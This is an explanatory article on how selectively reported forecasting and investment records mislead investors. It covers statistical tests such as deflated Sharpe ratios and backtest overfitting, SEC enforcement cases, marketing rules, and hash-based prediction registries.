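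An adviser who keeps writing after a wrong prediction is probably not running the plain letter scheme, but he may still be guessing. Each correct prediction multiplies the odds that he is right 60% of the time, rather than 50%, by 1.2, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.8. A forecaster who really is right 60% of the time would typically need about 150 predictions, or nearly three years of weekly emails, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

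### Asking for a longer run

*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2013) suggests that investors could also protect themselves by demanding so many correct predictions that faking them would cost more than the fraud could earn.

At the $0.004 per AI-written email assumed earlier, and if everyone keeps reading, a sender would spend about $524 to leave one person with 16 correct predictions. That is slightly more than a $500 subscription would bring in. If that person might invest $50,000, they would have to demand 23 correct predictions for the scheme to cost more than it could bring in. The sum is 100 times larger but takes only seven more predictions to offset, because each one doubles the sender's costs.

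This defense would reject nearly all honest forecasters. Someone who is right 60% of the time makes 16 correct predictions in a row only about once in 3,500 tries. Bailey and colleagues add that requiring enough correct predictions to stop a guesser may not stop a mediocre manager who uses the scheme to exaggerate a little real skill.

### The best of many Sharpe ratios

Investment returns vary in size, so counting correct predictions is not enough to judge an investment record. The usual measure is the *Sharpe ratio*, which is the average return in excess of a safe investment's, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns (how much they typically vary). A fund that beats a safe investment by an average of 8 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 16 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5.

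A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but luck will push the measured figure above or below that. With one year of data, the measured ratio has a standard deviation of about 1, and with y years, about 1/√y. If someone tries N such strategies and shows the best, its expected Sharpe ratio is approximately

(1/√y) × [(1 − γ) Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(eN))].

Here γ is about 0.5772, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability p. For ten trials and one year of data, the expression is

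0.4228 × 1.28 + 0.5772 × 1.79 ≈ 1.57,

and for 1,000 trials it is

0.4228 × 3.09 + 0.5772 × 3.38 ≈ 3.26.

For a strategy whose returns have a standard deviation of 15%, these ratios mean beating the safe rate by about 24 and 49 percentage points in a year, with no skill. CXO Advisory reports that simulations confirm the figure for 1,000 trials. The table extends the calculation to longer records.

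| Skill-less strategies tried | Expected best Sharpe ratio, 1 year of data | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 1.46 | 1.03 |
| 10,000 | 3.86 | 1.73 | 1.22 |

For a quick test, an investor can multiply a record's annual Sharpe ratio by the square root of its length in years and compare the result with the one-year column. A ratio of 1.2 over four years gives 2.4, slightly less than expected from the best of 100 worthless strategies.

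The formula assumes independent trials, but variations on one strategy usually overlap. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 days of random prices, then tested 8,800 monthly trading rules that differed in when to buy, how long to hold, when to cut losses and whether to bet on a rise or a fall. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. By the quick test, the best of 100 independent trials would have about the same ratio, so counting all 8,800 rules would set the hurdle too high. A standard test that ignored the search put the chance that the rule was worthless at less than 1%, even though the prices were random.

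### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The quick test ignores how far a record exceeds the hurdle, and it treats returns as if they followed a bell curve. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, proposed a measure that corrects for both the number of trials and the shape of the returns. It is

DSR = Z[(SR − SR₀) √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃ SR + ¼(g₄ − 1) SR²)].

SR is the measured Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for daily returns), and T is the number of periods. SR₀ is the highest ratio expected from N trials without skill, given how much the ratios varied between trials. The skewness g₃ is negative when large losses are more common than large gains, and the kurtosis g₄ is high when extreme returns are frequent. Z converts the result to a number between 0 and 1, and analysts usually look for at least 0.95.

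In an example from the blog post *Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (2018), a researcher tries 100 strategies and picks one with an annual Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 1,250 trading days, about five years. The ratios of the 100 strategies have a standard deviation of 0.71, so the hurdle is 0.71 × 2.53, or about 1.8. The chosen strategy, which also has occasional large losses, has a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.90, below the usual standard. If the researcher had tried only one strategy, the hurdle would be zero and the same formula would give more than 0.9999.

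The result depends on how much the trials vary. Bailey and López de Prado wrote in 2021 that a Sharpe ratio of 1 over ten years of daily returns is no longer significant if the researcher ran three or more independent trials. That is true only if the trials' Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation above about 0.56. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.32, and it would then take about nine trials for the ratio to lose significance. An examiner who asks for the number of trials should therefore also ask for all their results.

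The blog post mistakenly interprets 0.90 as a 10% chance that the strategy earns nothing. *Sharpe Ratio Inference* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, 2026) lists this among five recurring errors. The deflated ratio measures how surprising the result would be if the strategy were worthless. Calculating the chance that it is worthless also requires the base rate, as with the ten predictions.

Suppose that 10 of 1,000 strategies are genuine, and that a test passes 80% of the genuine ones and 5% of the others. About 8 genuine strategies and 50 worthless ones will pass, so a strategy that passes has a 14% chance of being genuine. The base rate of genuine findings may be low even in published research. Bailey and López de Prado describe a study in which 65% of 452 published signals for predicting stock returns failed an ordinary significance test, and 82% failed a stricter one that partly allowed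 for multiple trials.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Someone who has the results of every discarded version can test the selection process directly. A backtest is *overfitted* when its designer has tuned the strategy to accidents in the old data that will not recur. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, define the probability of overfitting as the chance that the version with the best results on one set of data will do worse than the median version on another. They estimate it as follows:

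1. Put the returns of every version into a table, with one column per version and one row per date.
2. Cut the dates into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose half of the blocks, find the version that did best in them, and see how it ranks in the other half.
4. Repeat this for every possible choice of half the blocks. With 16 blocks there are 12,870.
5. Count how often the best version in the chosen half ranked below the median in the other half.

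With pure noise, the probability of overfitting should be around 50%, because performance in one half doesn't predict performance in the other. Bailey and colleagues got 55% for the 8,800 trading rules on random prices. They then repeated the search on new random prices with a real pattern added, slightly higher returns on the first five days of each month, and the probability fell to 13%. The best rules in the two tests had similar Sharpe ratios, 1.27 and 1.54, so it would have been hard to tell the real pattern from the accidental one by the ratios alone.

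The probability can be high even when the chosen strategy is good. If all the versions are about equally good, the best one in the first half will often fall below the median in the second. The method also cannot detect errors that affect every version, such as trading costs set too low. A designer can easily make the estimate too low by leaving failed versions out of the table. The method is therefore more useful to an examiner who can demand the designer's files than to an investor who has only the brochure.

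### When the number of trials is unknown

Most sellers do not disclose how many strategies they tried, and some may not have counted. An investor can instead calculate how many worthless strategies a seller would have to try to get such a record by luck, then judge whether this seller could have tried that many.

For example, a Sharpe ratio of 1.65 over four years gives 3.3 in the quick test, about what luck would produce in the best of 1,000 trials. A company that incubates funds with real money is unlikely to have started 1,000 of them, but a company that designs indexes on a computer could try that many formulas in an afternoon. The record is therefore fairly good evidence of skill if it comes from the fund company, but almost none if it comes from the index designer.

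A rough guess at the number of trials is often enough, because the hurdle rises slowly. Going from 1,000 trials to 10,000 raises it only from 3.26 to 3.86. But the hurdle has no upper limit, so no backtest can rule out selection if the number of trials could be anything. Regulators and auditors can sometimes find the real number.

### Managers who imitate skill

A record can mislead even if it is complete and there was only one attempt. A fund manager with no skill can take a hidden risk that usually adds a little to the return but occasionally wipes out the fund. Until that happens, the returns look like those of a skilled manager.

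Foster and Young (2007), in *The Hedge Fund Game*, calculated how often this would work. The principle is that of a fair bet. To add 10% to a year's return, the manager must accept a 1 in 11 chance of losing everything, so he succeeds with probability 1/1.1, or 91%. In general, a manager who wants to multiply the benchmark's return by x₁ in the first year, x₂ in the second, and so on can succeed with probability of at least

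1 / (x₁ × x₂ × … × x_T).

For 10% a year over five years, this is 1/1.1^5, or 62%. Most managers who tried this would have an excellent five-year record, but averaged across all the managers who tried, investors would have gained nothing over the benchmark.

The formula also gives a limit on what such a record can prove. Even a manager skilled enough to beat the benchmark by 10% every year without fail is only 1.6 times as likely as the imitator to have this five-year record. The ratio grows only as fast as the fund's value relative to the benchmark, which is 10% a year here, so it would take 32 years to reach 20 to 1.

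The deflated Sharpe ratio does not solve this problem, because it penalizes strategies for large losses only after they happen, and the imitator's record contains none until the fund collapses.

Foster and Young point out that an honest manager can produce the same record by taking large risks and then mistake the good luck for skill. Their later article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), shows that no pay scheme can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones on the basis of past returns alone. Delaying bonuses or taking them back after losses does not remove the problem unless investors can also see the manager's positions and strategies. Investors therefore have reason to ask what the fund holds and what would make it lose most of its value.

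### Forecasters who pass tests without knowing anything

Some forecasters give probabilities, such as a 70% chance of rain, instead of yes-or-no predictions. One common test is *calibration*, which checks whether it rained on about 70% of the days when the forecaster said 70%. A forecaster can easily pass this test without making useful predictions. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says "30%" every day is perfectly calibrated.

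Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, proved that the problem extends far beyond calibration. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather, not even how often it rains, can be likely to pass a test whatever happens, under these conditions:

- The test almost always passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities, whatever those probabilities are.
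- The verdict at any time depends only on the outcomes so far and the forecasts made along the way.
- The forecaster knows how the test works, can choose forecasts at random, and is tested alone.

The reasoning is simplest for a test that ends on a fixed date. The test can be treated as a game in which the forecaster tries to pass and an opponent controls the weather. By the first condition, a forecaster who knew the opponent's probabilities could almost always pass by reporting them. A basic theorem of game theory then implies that a single randomized method of forecasting does about as well against any opponent, without the forecaster knowing what the opponent will do. Olszewski and Sandroni extended the result to tests with no fixed end.

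This result does not help anyone guess ten market movements in a row. A test that demands ten correct yes-or-no predictions violates the first condition, because an expert who knows that the events are coin flips would usually fail it. An investor can accept that, since an expert who can only tell her that the odds are even is no use to her. She can therefore require forecasts to beat a simple rule, such as always stating the base rate, and the result will not apply to her test.

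Another solution is to ask for conditional predictions in advance, such as what the forecaster expects for March if the market falls in February, and what he expects if it rises. Olszewski and Sandroni showed that some tests using such predictions are impossible for an ignorant forecaster to pass, because he must commit to predictions about situations that may never arise.

### Backtests of AI trading strategies

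Trading strategies based on large language models have a further problem that correcting for the number of trials cannot fix. If a model was trained on text from 2024, that text may include what happened to a share in 2021, so a backtest on 2021 prices may measure recall rather than skill at prediction. This can inflate the record even if the designer made only one attempt and hid nothing.

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) found that language models could recall the exact values of major economic indicators from the period covered by their training data. Telling a model to ignore what happened after a certain date did not reliably prevent this. Nor did hiding names, because the models were good at working out from a few clues which company a text was about.

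Narrow tests can also make these strategies look better than they are. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, retested strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks, and found that the advantages reported in earlier, narrower tests shrank considerably. The strategies were too cautious when markets rose and too aggressive when markets fell. A strategy can fail this wider test even if its designer didn't cheat, because it may have happened to suit a few familiar stocks over a short period.

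The safest evidence is a strategy's performance after its model's training data end, with the model and its instructions unchanged. Such records are usually short because developers release new models often. A Sharpe ratio of 2 over six months gives only 1.4 in the quick test, which is lower than the best score expected from ten worthless strategies. An AI system that writes and tests its own strategies can try thousands.

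## How regulators find false records and what the rules require

Investors usually have to guess how many failures a seller has left out, but regulators can often find out by demanding account statements, trading records and mailing lists. Regulators can't read every seller's files, so they also use statistics to choose whom to investigate.

### Advertisements and account statements

The simplest way to test an advertised return is to ask which accounts earned it and read their statements. Walker said in 2000 that fraudulent advertising was the most frequent serious problem SEC examiners found at investment advisers. In one case, the SEC alleged that Yun Soo Oh Park, who sold stock picks online as "Tokyo Joe", had calculated his advertised returns using winning trades he never made, which his own brokerage statements could have exposed.

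Few examinations lead to a public case. According to Walker, SEC staff examined 1,400 advisory firms in 1999 and sent deficiency letters to 90% of them, but referred only 4% for enforcement. An investor who finds no enforcement case against a firm has therefore learned little about its advertising.

Examiners can also compare a fund's marketing with what it owns. The SEC's *Special Review of Fund Advertising* (2000) announced that staff would check funds' stated objectives against the investments they had made. This check can reveal when a fund's advertisements left out the source of a good year, as Van Kampen's did.

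An advertised return can be accurate for one account and still mislead if that account is unrepresentative. National Law Review's *Unrepresentative Returns* (2024) describes a Pennsylvania hedge fund manager that advertised its fund's performance using a single investor's results. Managers often use the results of an investor who has been in the fund since the first day, but the SEC found that this investor's results were not representative. As in the split-prediction scheme, the manager selected among people instead of dates, and an examiner could discover this only by looking at other investors' results.

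### F-Squared's seven-year record

F-Squared Investments, a Massachusetts firm, sold a backtest as a real record on a much larger scale. Howard Present, a former mutual fund executive, launched the firm in 2006. Two years later it had $189 in revenue and more than $600,000 in losses, according to Fortune (2014). That summer he licensed a strategy from a wealth adviser, whose 20-year-old intern had developed it. The strategy signaled when to buy and sell ETFs that each covered one sector of the stock market. F-Squared called it AlphaSector and launched its first index that autumn.

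F-Squared advertised a successful record going back to April 2001, which it said was based on real investments for real clients and "not backtested". According to the SEC (2014), the algorithm did not exist for the first seven years of that record. In 2008, Present told an assistant to calculate what it would have earned. Fortune reports that a press release claimed $100 million in client assets when the firm had none.

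An analyst had also dated each signal in the backtest a week too early, before the price change that produced it. Suppose an ETF rises 3% one week, which triggers a signal to buy, and falls 1% the next. An investor who follows the signal loses 1%, but the mistaken backtest records a gain of 3%. The SEC said the error inflated the results by about 350%. It also alleged that the analyst tried to explain the possible mistake to Present in September 2008, and that F-Squared advertised the inflated figures for another five years.

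AlphaSector attracted more than $28 billion. F-Squared admitted wrongdoing and paid $35 million. Present went to trial, where a jury took less than a day to find him liable on every charge, and a judge ordered him to pay over $13 million, according to the SEC's *Court Orders Former F-Squared CEO to Pay Over $13 Million* (2018). An appeals court dismissed his case in January 2019 (SEC, 2019).

Other firms had repeated the record to their own clients. The SEC's *Mutual Fund Adviser Advertised False Performance Claims* (2015) reports that Virtus Investment Advisers, which hired F-Squared to help manage mutual funds, paid $16.5 million for advertising it. Thirteen more firms paid penalties for passing on F-Squared's claims without getting enough documentation, according to the SEC's *Investment Advisers Paying Penalties for Advertising False Performance Claims* (2016). An investor who saw the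 same seven-year record in several firms' brochures was seeing claims that all came from F-Squared.

The record began five years before the firm did, which alone should have raised a question. A new firm can have an older record if somebody else earned it, but a buyer could have asked who that was and requested one client's statement from 2003, which could not have existed. An examination by the SEC's Boston office eventually led to the investigation.

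### Returns that are too high or too smooth

The SEC also screens reported returns to decide which funds to examine. In its Aberrational Performance Inquiry, staff used their own risk models to look for hedge fund returns that did not fit a fund's strategy or benchmarks, according to the SEC (2011). The National Law Review reported that they looked for funds that steadily beat market indexes by 3%. Honest funds sometimes do that too, so a match was only a reason to look further.

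The SEC announced four cases from the inquiry on December 1, 2011. In one, it alleged that the fund manager Michael Balboa had given invented prices for two rarely traded securities to two brokers, who passed them to the fund's outside valuation agent and its auditor. This inflated the value of the holdings by as much as $163 million, and the false returns helped attract at least $410 million from investors. Investors who hear that an outside firm values a fund should therefore ask where that firm gets its prices.

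In another case, ThinkStrategy Capital Management allegedly overstated a fund's performance and made its returns look consistently positive and stable. The other two cases mainly concerned hidden investments and conflicts of interest. The screen therefore seems more useful for choosing which funds to examine than for identifying what is wrong with them.

Researchers have found signs of smoothing across many funds. A manager can avoid reporting a small loss by valuing the fund slightly too high, so if many managers do this, there will be too few returns just below zero. *Change You Can Believe In?* (Patton, Ramadorai and Streatfield, 2012) describes earlier work by Bollen and Pool, who found this gap in hedge funds' monthly returns. The gap disappeared in two-month returns, as one would expect if managers overstated a fund's value one month and corrected it the next. This is good evidence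 about hedge funds as a group, but a single fund may have no small losses simply by luck.

### Winning trades sent to favored accounts

An adviser can also create a selected record by deciding which client gets each trade, a practice known as cherry-picking:

1. The adviser buys shares in a combined account without recording which clients they are for.
2. The adviser waits to see whether the price rises.
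3. The adviser then assigns winning trades to a favored account, often his own, and losing trades to other clients.

Every trade in the favored account is real and its statements match market prices, but the losing trades are in other people's accounts. This adviser can make one trade and decide afterwards whose record to put it in, whereas the letter writer has to make both predictions before the event.

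A delay between placing a trade and assigning it to an account is one of the main warning signs, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Investigators can then calculate how often chance would produce the same pattern. Suppose an adviser makes 20 trades, of which ten gain and ten lose, and puts ten of them in his own account. If he assigned them at random, he would have a 1 in 184,756 chance of getting all ten winners and about a 1 in 1,800 chance of getting at least nine.

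The SEC used a larger version of this test in a case against Mark Welhouse, a Wisconsin adviser who traded options on an S&P 500 fund. On the first day, the options he put in his own accounts gained an average of 6.28%, while those he put in clients' accounts lost 5.05%. The SEC (2015) alleged that he made $442,319 by keeping the better trades for himself. Its staff ran a simulation one million times and concluded that luck could not explain the difference. The case was the first from a project in which the SEC analyzed trading records from custodians, the firms that hold clients' investments. These records let the SEC find suspicious advisers without a client complaint.

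CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Counterarguments to SEC Statistical Analysis in Enforcement Actions and Inquiries* (2017) argues that such odds do not prove fraud. The post, by an economist at a consulting firm and a partner at a law firm, notes that an adviser may buy risky options for himself and safer ones for his clients. An option that loses money may also be protecting a client against a loss elsewhere. And if the SEC tests enough advisers, some will look suspicious by chance.

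The last objection is weak at the odds the SEC usually reports. If it tested 10,000 honest advisers and accused only those whose results had odds below one in a million, it would have about a 1% chance of accusing any of them. The point about different strategies is more serious. The odds are valid only if an honest adviser's choice of account is unrelated to how a trade performs on its first day, which may not be true of an honest adviser who takes more risk for himself.

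The blog also argues that the gap between Welhouse and his clients looks less unusual because these options can move by about 20 percentage points in a day. A single trade can vary that much, but averages over many trades vary much less. With 100 independent trades in each group, chance would typically produce a gap of about three points between the averages. The actual gap was 11 points.

### Courts and statistical evidence

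In *Securities and Exchange Commission versus World Tree Financial, L.L.C* (Higginson, 2022), a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC can prove cherry-picking without direct evidence. Wesley Perkins, who chose investments for the Louisiana adviser World Tree, assigned 90% of his trades after the market had closed. An SEC economist found that for three years he had given the good trades to his own accounts and most clients, and the bad ones to one client and that client's business. She put the odds of this happening by chance at less than one in a million. The court upheld the verdict against Perkins and an order to hand over $347,947 plus interest.

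The SEC had other evidence. The custodian, Charles Schwab, had noticed the pattern in 2015 and asked for records, and World Tree replied that it did not keep them after assigning the trades. The trial judge found Perkins's explanations implausible. Higginson contrasted this case with one from 2004 that the SEC lost despite its statistics. The judge in the 2004 case believed the trades reflected clients' strategies, and an employee who had processed nearly all the paperwork testified that no such scheme could have happened without her knowledge.

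Prosecutors had more trouble with a criminal case, where they must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In November 2024 they charged Ken Leech, former co-chief investment officer of the bond manager Western Asset, with favoring one of his strategies over another. Morningstar's *Storied Bond Trader Ken Leech Makes His Last Trade* reports that they planned to rely on professors who would testify that chance could not explain the pattern. Because Leech traded manually, there was no electronic record of which account he had in mind for each trade. Morningstar notes that this made it hard for him to argue his innocence and for prosecutors to prove his guilt.

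Days before the trial in June 2026, prosecutors agreed to drop the five trading charges, and Leech pleaded guilty to obstruction. He admitted falsely testifying to the SEC that he knew where each trade would go when he placed it. The Department of Justice still described his trading as a scheme that defrauded clients, but he did not admit to that. Western Asset settled with the SEC for $100 million, also without admitting the trading charges. In October, Leech agreed to pay $3 million to settle the SEC's civil case (Kelly, 2026, *Former Western Asset Management star bond manager fined $3 million*).

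A note made at the time of each trade could have settled both disputes. World Tree's manual let Perkins write down, before placing an order, how many shares each account would get. An adviser who does this can't reassign profitable trades later without leaving evidence, and an honest adviser can use the notes to show that he didn't reassign any.

### Comparing old and new copies of a database

A rewritten record is easy to detect if somebody kept an earlier copy. *Rewriting History* (Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston) compared seven copies of a database of stock analysts' recommendations, downloaded between 2000 and 2007. Each copy should have contained the same history as the one before, plus the new recommendations, but between 1.6% and 21.7% of the records differed from one copy to the next.

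The largest change was between the copies downloaded in 2004 and 2005, when 92,244 old recommendations disappeared. Between the 2003 and 2004 copies, 2,411 recommendations changed, for example from "buy" to "hold", and 18,059 lost the analyst's name. Removing an analyst's name from a bad recommendation makes the analyst's track record look better than it was.

The changes affected measures of skill, making analysts' success look more persistent in the copies from 2001 to 2005 than in a corrected version. Recommendations that differed from what most analysts were advising were more likely to have changed. But Thomson Financial, the company that ran the database, blamed mistakes in handling the data, and some changes came from brokers' requests to convert old recommendations to a new rating scale. The patterns show that the changes were not random, but that is far from enough to show that anyone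 made them to improve an analyst's record.

Hedge funds report their own returns to databases, so they can revise old returns. Patton and colleagues compared 40 copies of several databases from 2007 to 2011. In the final version of the study, which Patton (2016) summarizes, 45% of 12,128 funds had changed at least one old monthly return by 0.01 percentage points or more. About 21% had changed one by at least 1 percentage point, which is more than the average monthly return of 0.62%.

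Funds revised their past returns downwards more often than upwards, and the downward revisions were larger. The working paper describes a fund that reported a double-digit gain for the last quarter of 2008, which put it in the top tenth of funds. A few months later it changed the gain to a large loss, and in 2009 it closed. Someone who invested during those months would have relied on a return that the fund later replaced.

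Institutional Investor argued that many of the revisions were too small to matter and that investors expect them, because managers often send out preliminary estimates. This is a fair objection to the 45% figure, but it is less convincing for the larger changes or for the half of all revisions that altered returns more than a year old. Patton also found that obvious typing errors explained less than 2% of revisions. Funds that had never revised their returns later outperformed the others by about 3.6% a year, so a revision is a bad sign even if the fund had an innocent reason for it.

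Investors can use this method without legal powers. They can save a copy of a fund's monthly returns when they first consider investing, download them again six months later, and ask the manager to explain any differences.

### Exposing a split-prediction scheme

None of these cases involved a split-prediction scheme, but the same methods could expose one if investigators compare what different people received.

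Investigators could begin by pooling complaints. The people most likely to complain are those who paid for a prediction that turned out wrong. In the letter scheme, these people all received the same correct predictions before they paid. If the sender split the paying customers again, those who lost also all received the same wrong prediction, so their complaints would still match. Investigators therefore also need messages from people who dropped out earlier or who won with the last prediction. A public appeal should ask for messages from everyone the sender contacted, including people who lost nothing.

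Test accounts avoid the need to wait for complaints. If investigators have m accounts on the list before the first prediction, and the sender divides the list at random, the chance that at least two of them receive opposite predictions is

1 − 1/2^(m−1).

This is 50% for two accounts, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. The accounts must appear unconnected and be in different places, since a sender might give everyone in one country the same prediction. They must also be on the list from the start, because accounts that join late may all receive the surviving branch's predictions.

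The mailing list would be the best evidence. With a court order, investigators could seize it and see which prediction each person received and when the sender stopped writing to them. An honest newsletter also loses readers after a wrong prediction, but it sends everyone the same prediction, and the readers who leave choose to unsubscribe.

The favored-account test works here too. Suppose a sender gives predictions to 20 people, ten of whom receive the correct one, and then writes again only to those ten. If he had chosen ten of the 20 at random, the chance of picking exactly those people would be 1 in 184,756, as in the trading example.

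All this depends on getting enough messages, and an investigation that relies on complaints might never start. In the earlier example with 80% retention, 410 of 100,000 people were left after six rounds. If 10% of them pay, half of those receive a wrong prediction, and one in ten of the losers complains, the regulator will receive about two complaints, since the other 99,590 people have little reason to complain.

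Private chats make it harder to collect evidence, especially if messages are deleted automatically or the platform cannot read them. Senders abroad can ignore a subpoena, and may keep the mailing list where local police won't seize it. If a sender uses several names, investigators also have to prove that opposite predictions came from the same person. Payment records or shared accounts might prove this.

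Public channels are easier to monitor. In April 2026 South Korea's Financial Supervisory Service announced a task force on people who give financial advice online, according to Asia Business Daily's *Beware of Finfluencer Recommendations on YouTube*. The agency had found signs of illegal activity on five YouTube channels, four of which gave investment advice without registering. Officials can prove a missing registration without checking any predictions. The agency also asked the public to report suspicious cases, which suggests that it didn't expect to find them all through its own monitoring.

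### The SEC's Marketing Rule

US advisers registered with the SEC must follow its Marketing Rule, which it adopted in December 2020 and began applying in November 2022. They may not include or leave out results in a way that is not fair and balanced, and they must be able to support factual claims if the SEC asks. They also have to keep copies of their advertisements, so a registered adviser who sent opposite predictions would either have both versions on file or be breaking another rule. The table gives the main conditions for advertising different kinds of returns.

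| What the adviser advertises | Main condition |
|---|---|
| Returns before fees | Show returns after fees at least as prominently |
| Related performance: results of similar portfolios | Include all of them, unless omitting some does not make the results materially higher |
| Extracted performance: results of part of a portfolio | Provide the whole portfolio's results, or offer to |
| Hypothetical performance: backtests, model portfolios and targets | Make sure it suits the intended audience, and explain the assumptions, risks and limits |

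The condition on related performance comes closest to requiring a complete record, because an adviser with eight similar portfolios can't advertise only the best one. The rule is weaker on backtests, since it requires advisers to explain how they calculated the result but doesn't expressly require them to say how many other formulas they tried. Mutual fund advertisements follow separate rules.

The SEC brought its first case under the rule in August 2023, against Titan Global Capital Management, which had advertised an annualized return of up to 2,700% for a cryptocurrency strategy. Titan got this figure by assuming that three weeks of hypothetical gains would continue for a year. A three-week gain of about 21% is enough to produce it. Titan paid more than $1 million.

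The next month the SEC fined nine firms a total of $850,000, mostly for showing hypothetical returns to the general public on their websites without the required policies. Five more firms paid $200,000 in April 2024, and another nine paid $1.24 million that September over untrue claims, endorsements and ratings. Most of these penalties were small. Many of the violations were visible on public websites, so the cases are weak evidence of how well the SEC can find false records in private messages.

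In March 2025 SEC staff relaxed their interpretation of the rule. They had expected advisers who advertised a single investment to show its return after fees. Advisers can now show only the return before fees, if they show the whole portfolio's returns before and after fees at least as prominently, over a period that includes the one shown for the investment. This makes it easier to advertise one winner, but readers probably learn more from the whole portfolio's return than from seeing a small deduction for fees on one investment.

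The SEC's rule generally covers messages to more than one person, and private messages that contain hypothetical performance. When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that adding someone's name to a bulk email does not make the email private. An AI system could write each person a separate message making the same offer. The SEC would probably treat these messages as advertising too, but an adviser could argue that they were private conversations.

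### Newsletters and the Lowe decision

Many sellers of predictions don't have to register as advisers, because US law excludes publishers of genuine financial publications with a general and regular circulation. The Supreme Court applied this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration after he was convicted of several crimes, including taking a client's money. It then tried to stop him from publishing investment newsletters. The court ruled that he could continue because his newsletters gave the same impersonal advice to every subscriber.

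The decision protects honest newsletter writers, but it also means that the Marketing Rule does not apply and that examiners do not routinely compare a newsletter's advertising with its author's accounts. Publishers must still obey the laws against fraud, which the SEC and the FTC used to bring the newsletter cases described earlier.

A split-prediction scheme would probably fall outside the exclusion. The court expected a genuine publication to offer disinterested commentary, and someone who deliberately sends half the subscribers the wrong prediction is not doing that. Conflicting letters would also be hard to describe as one publication in general circulation. A seller whose AI system asks about a customer's savings and recommends particular shares would be giving personal advice, which the exclusion does not cover. However, investigators would usually need to see the messages to discover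 any of this.

Betting tips are not investment advice, so tipsters are outside these rules. The cases against them generally rely on laws against fraud.

### British rules on past performance

Britain's FCA limits how firms can present past performance to ordinary investors. The figures must cover the previous five years, or the whole time the investment has been on offer if that is shorter, in complete 12-month periods. They must not be the most prominent part of the advertisement, and the firm must state their source and warn that past performance is not a reliable guide to the future. These rules stop a firm from advertising only its best 18 months, but they do not require it to disclose similar funds that it closed or to have its figures verified by an outside body, such as India's new agency.

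A firm can show a backtest if it uses real past figures for the same investment, a very similar one, or the assets underlying it, and labels the result as simulated. F-Squared would have broken this rule by presenting a backtest as real. But a designer who tried 1,000 formulas on real prices and showed only the best could still comply with the rule.

British law is stricter about newsletters than US law. A publication loses its exemption from authorization if its main purpose is to give investment advice, so a tip sheet generally needs the FCA's permission. An unauthorized business also commits a crime if it sends people in Britain an invitation to invest, unless an authorized firm has approved the invitation or an exemption applies. The FCA can therefore warn the public about an unauthorized sender after the first invitation, before anyone knows which predictions will come true.

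## Designing a prediction registry that resists selection

Regulators usually look for missing failures after people have lost money, and many sellers of predictions are outside their rules. A prediction registry is a body or system that receives predictions before the outcome and publishes all the results, so it would collect the evidence earlier. Proving that a forecaster made no other predictions is much harder than proving that nobody altered a prediction after the event, which is easy and costs almost nothing.

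### Hashes, commitments and timestamps

A *cryptographic hash function* turns any text or file into a short, fixed-length code called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one character gives a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. For example, the common function SHA-256 turns a file containing "Hello World!" into a 64-character code that begins 03ba204e.

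A forecaster can use a hash to make a *commitment*, a published code that fixes a hidden text so that nobody can change it later:

1. The forecaster writes down a prediction and adds a long random number.
2. She publishes the hash of the two together.
3. After the event, she publishes the prediction and the random number.
4. Anyone can hash them again and check that the result matches the published code.

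She needs the random number because short predictions are easy to guess. If she hashed only "the index will rise", a reader could hash both that sentence and "the index will fall" and see which one matched her code. She should also include her name in the text, or a rival could copy the code and later claim the prediction as his own.

A *timestamp* is proof that a text or commitment existed by a certain time. A company could provide one by signing the hash and the time, but it could also sign a false time for a friend. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for a way to prevent this. Their model was a scientist's notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later.

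In Haber and Stornetta's digital timestamping scheme, each certificate contains its sequence number, the time, the client's identity, the document's hash and information from the previous certificate. To insert a false certificate into last week's sequence, the timestamping company would have to change all the later ones, which other clients already hold. Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the company could still prepare a long fake sequence with accomplices. Just's *Some Timestamping Protocol Failures* demonstrates a collusion attack on their scheme.

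Under the internet standard RFC 3161 (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), a trusted authority signs the hash and the time. OpenTimestamps, a free service by the software developer Peter Todd, instead combines many hashes into one and records it in a transaction on Bitcoin's public ledger.

According to Todd, Bitcoin's time is very likely accurate to within two or three hours, and almost certainly to within a day. That is good enough for an election forecast made a month ahead, but not for a football prediction supposedly made ten minutes before kickoff. A registry that relies on Bitcoin's time should therefore close entries at least a day before the event.

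### Committing to every possible sequence

A person with no skill can get a genuine timestamp for a perfect set of predictions by committing to every possible set. For ten yes-or-no events, they would commit to all 1,024 possible sequences before the first event and reveal only the correct one after the last. The hash will match and the date will be right, but neither will show that the person made 1,023 other commitments.

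A timestamp proves that a prediction existed, but it doesn't prove that it was the only one. Todd makes the same point about a dispute over what a colleague wrote in a chat. Someone who expected the dispute could have timestamped two conflicting versions of the conversation.

Revealing only the winning commitments is more dangerous than the letter scheme, which leaves other people holding wrong predictions. Commitments need no recipients, so nobody else has evidence of the failures, and the forecaster can show the winning sequence to everyone. If the audience accepts a separate commitment for each event, the forecaster needs only 20, as with the deleted World Cup posts.

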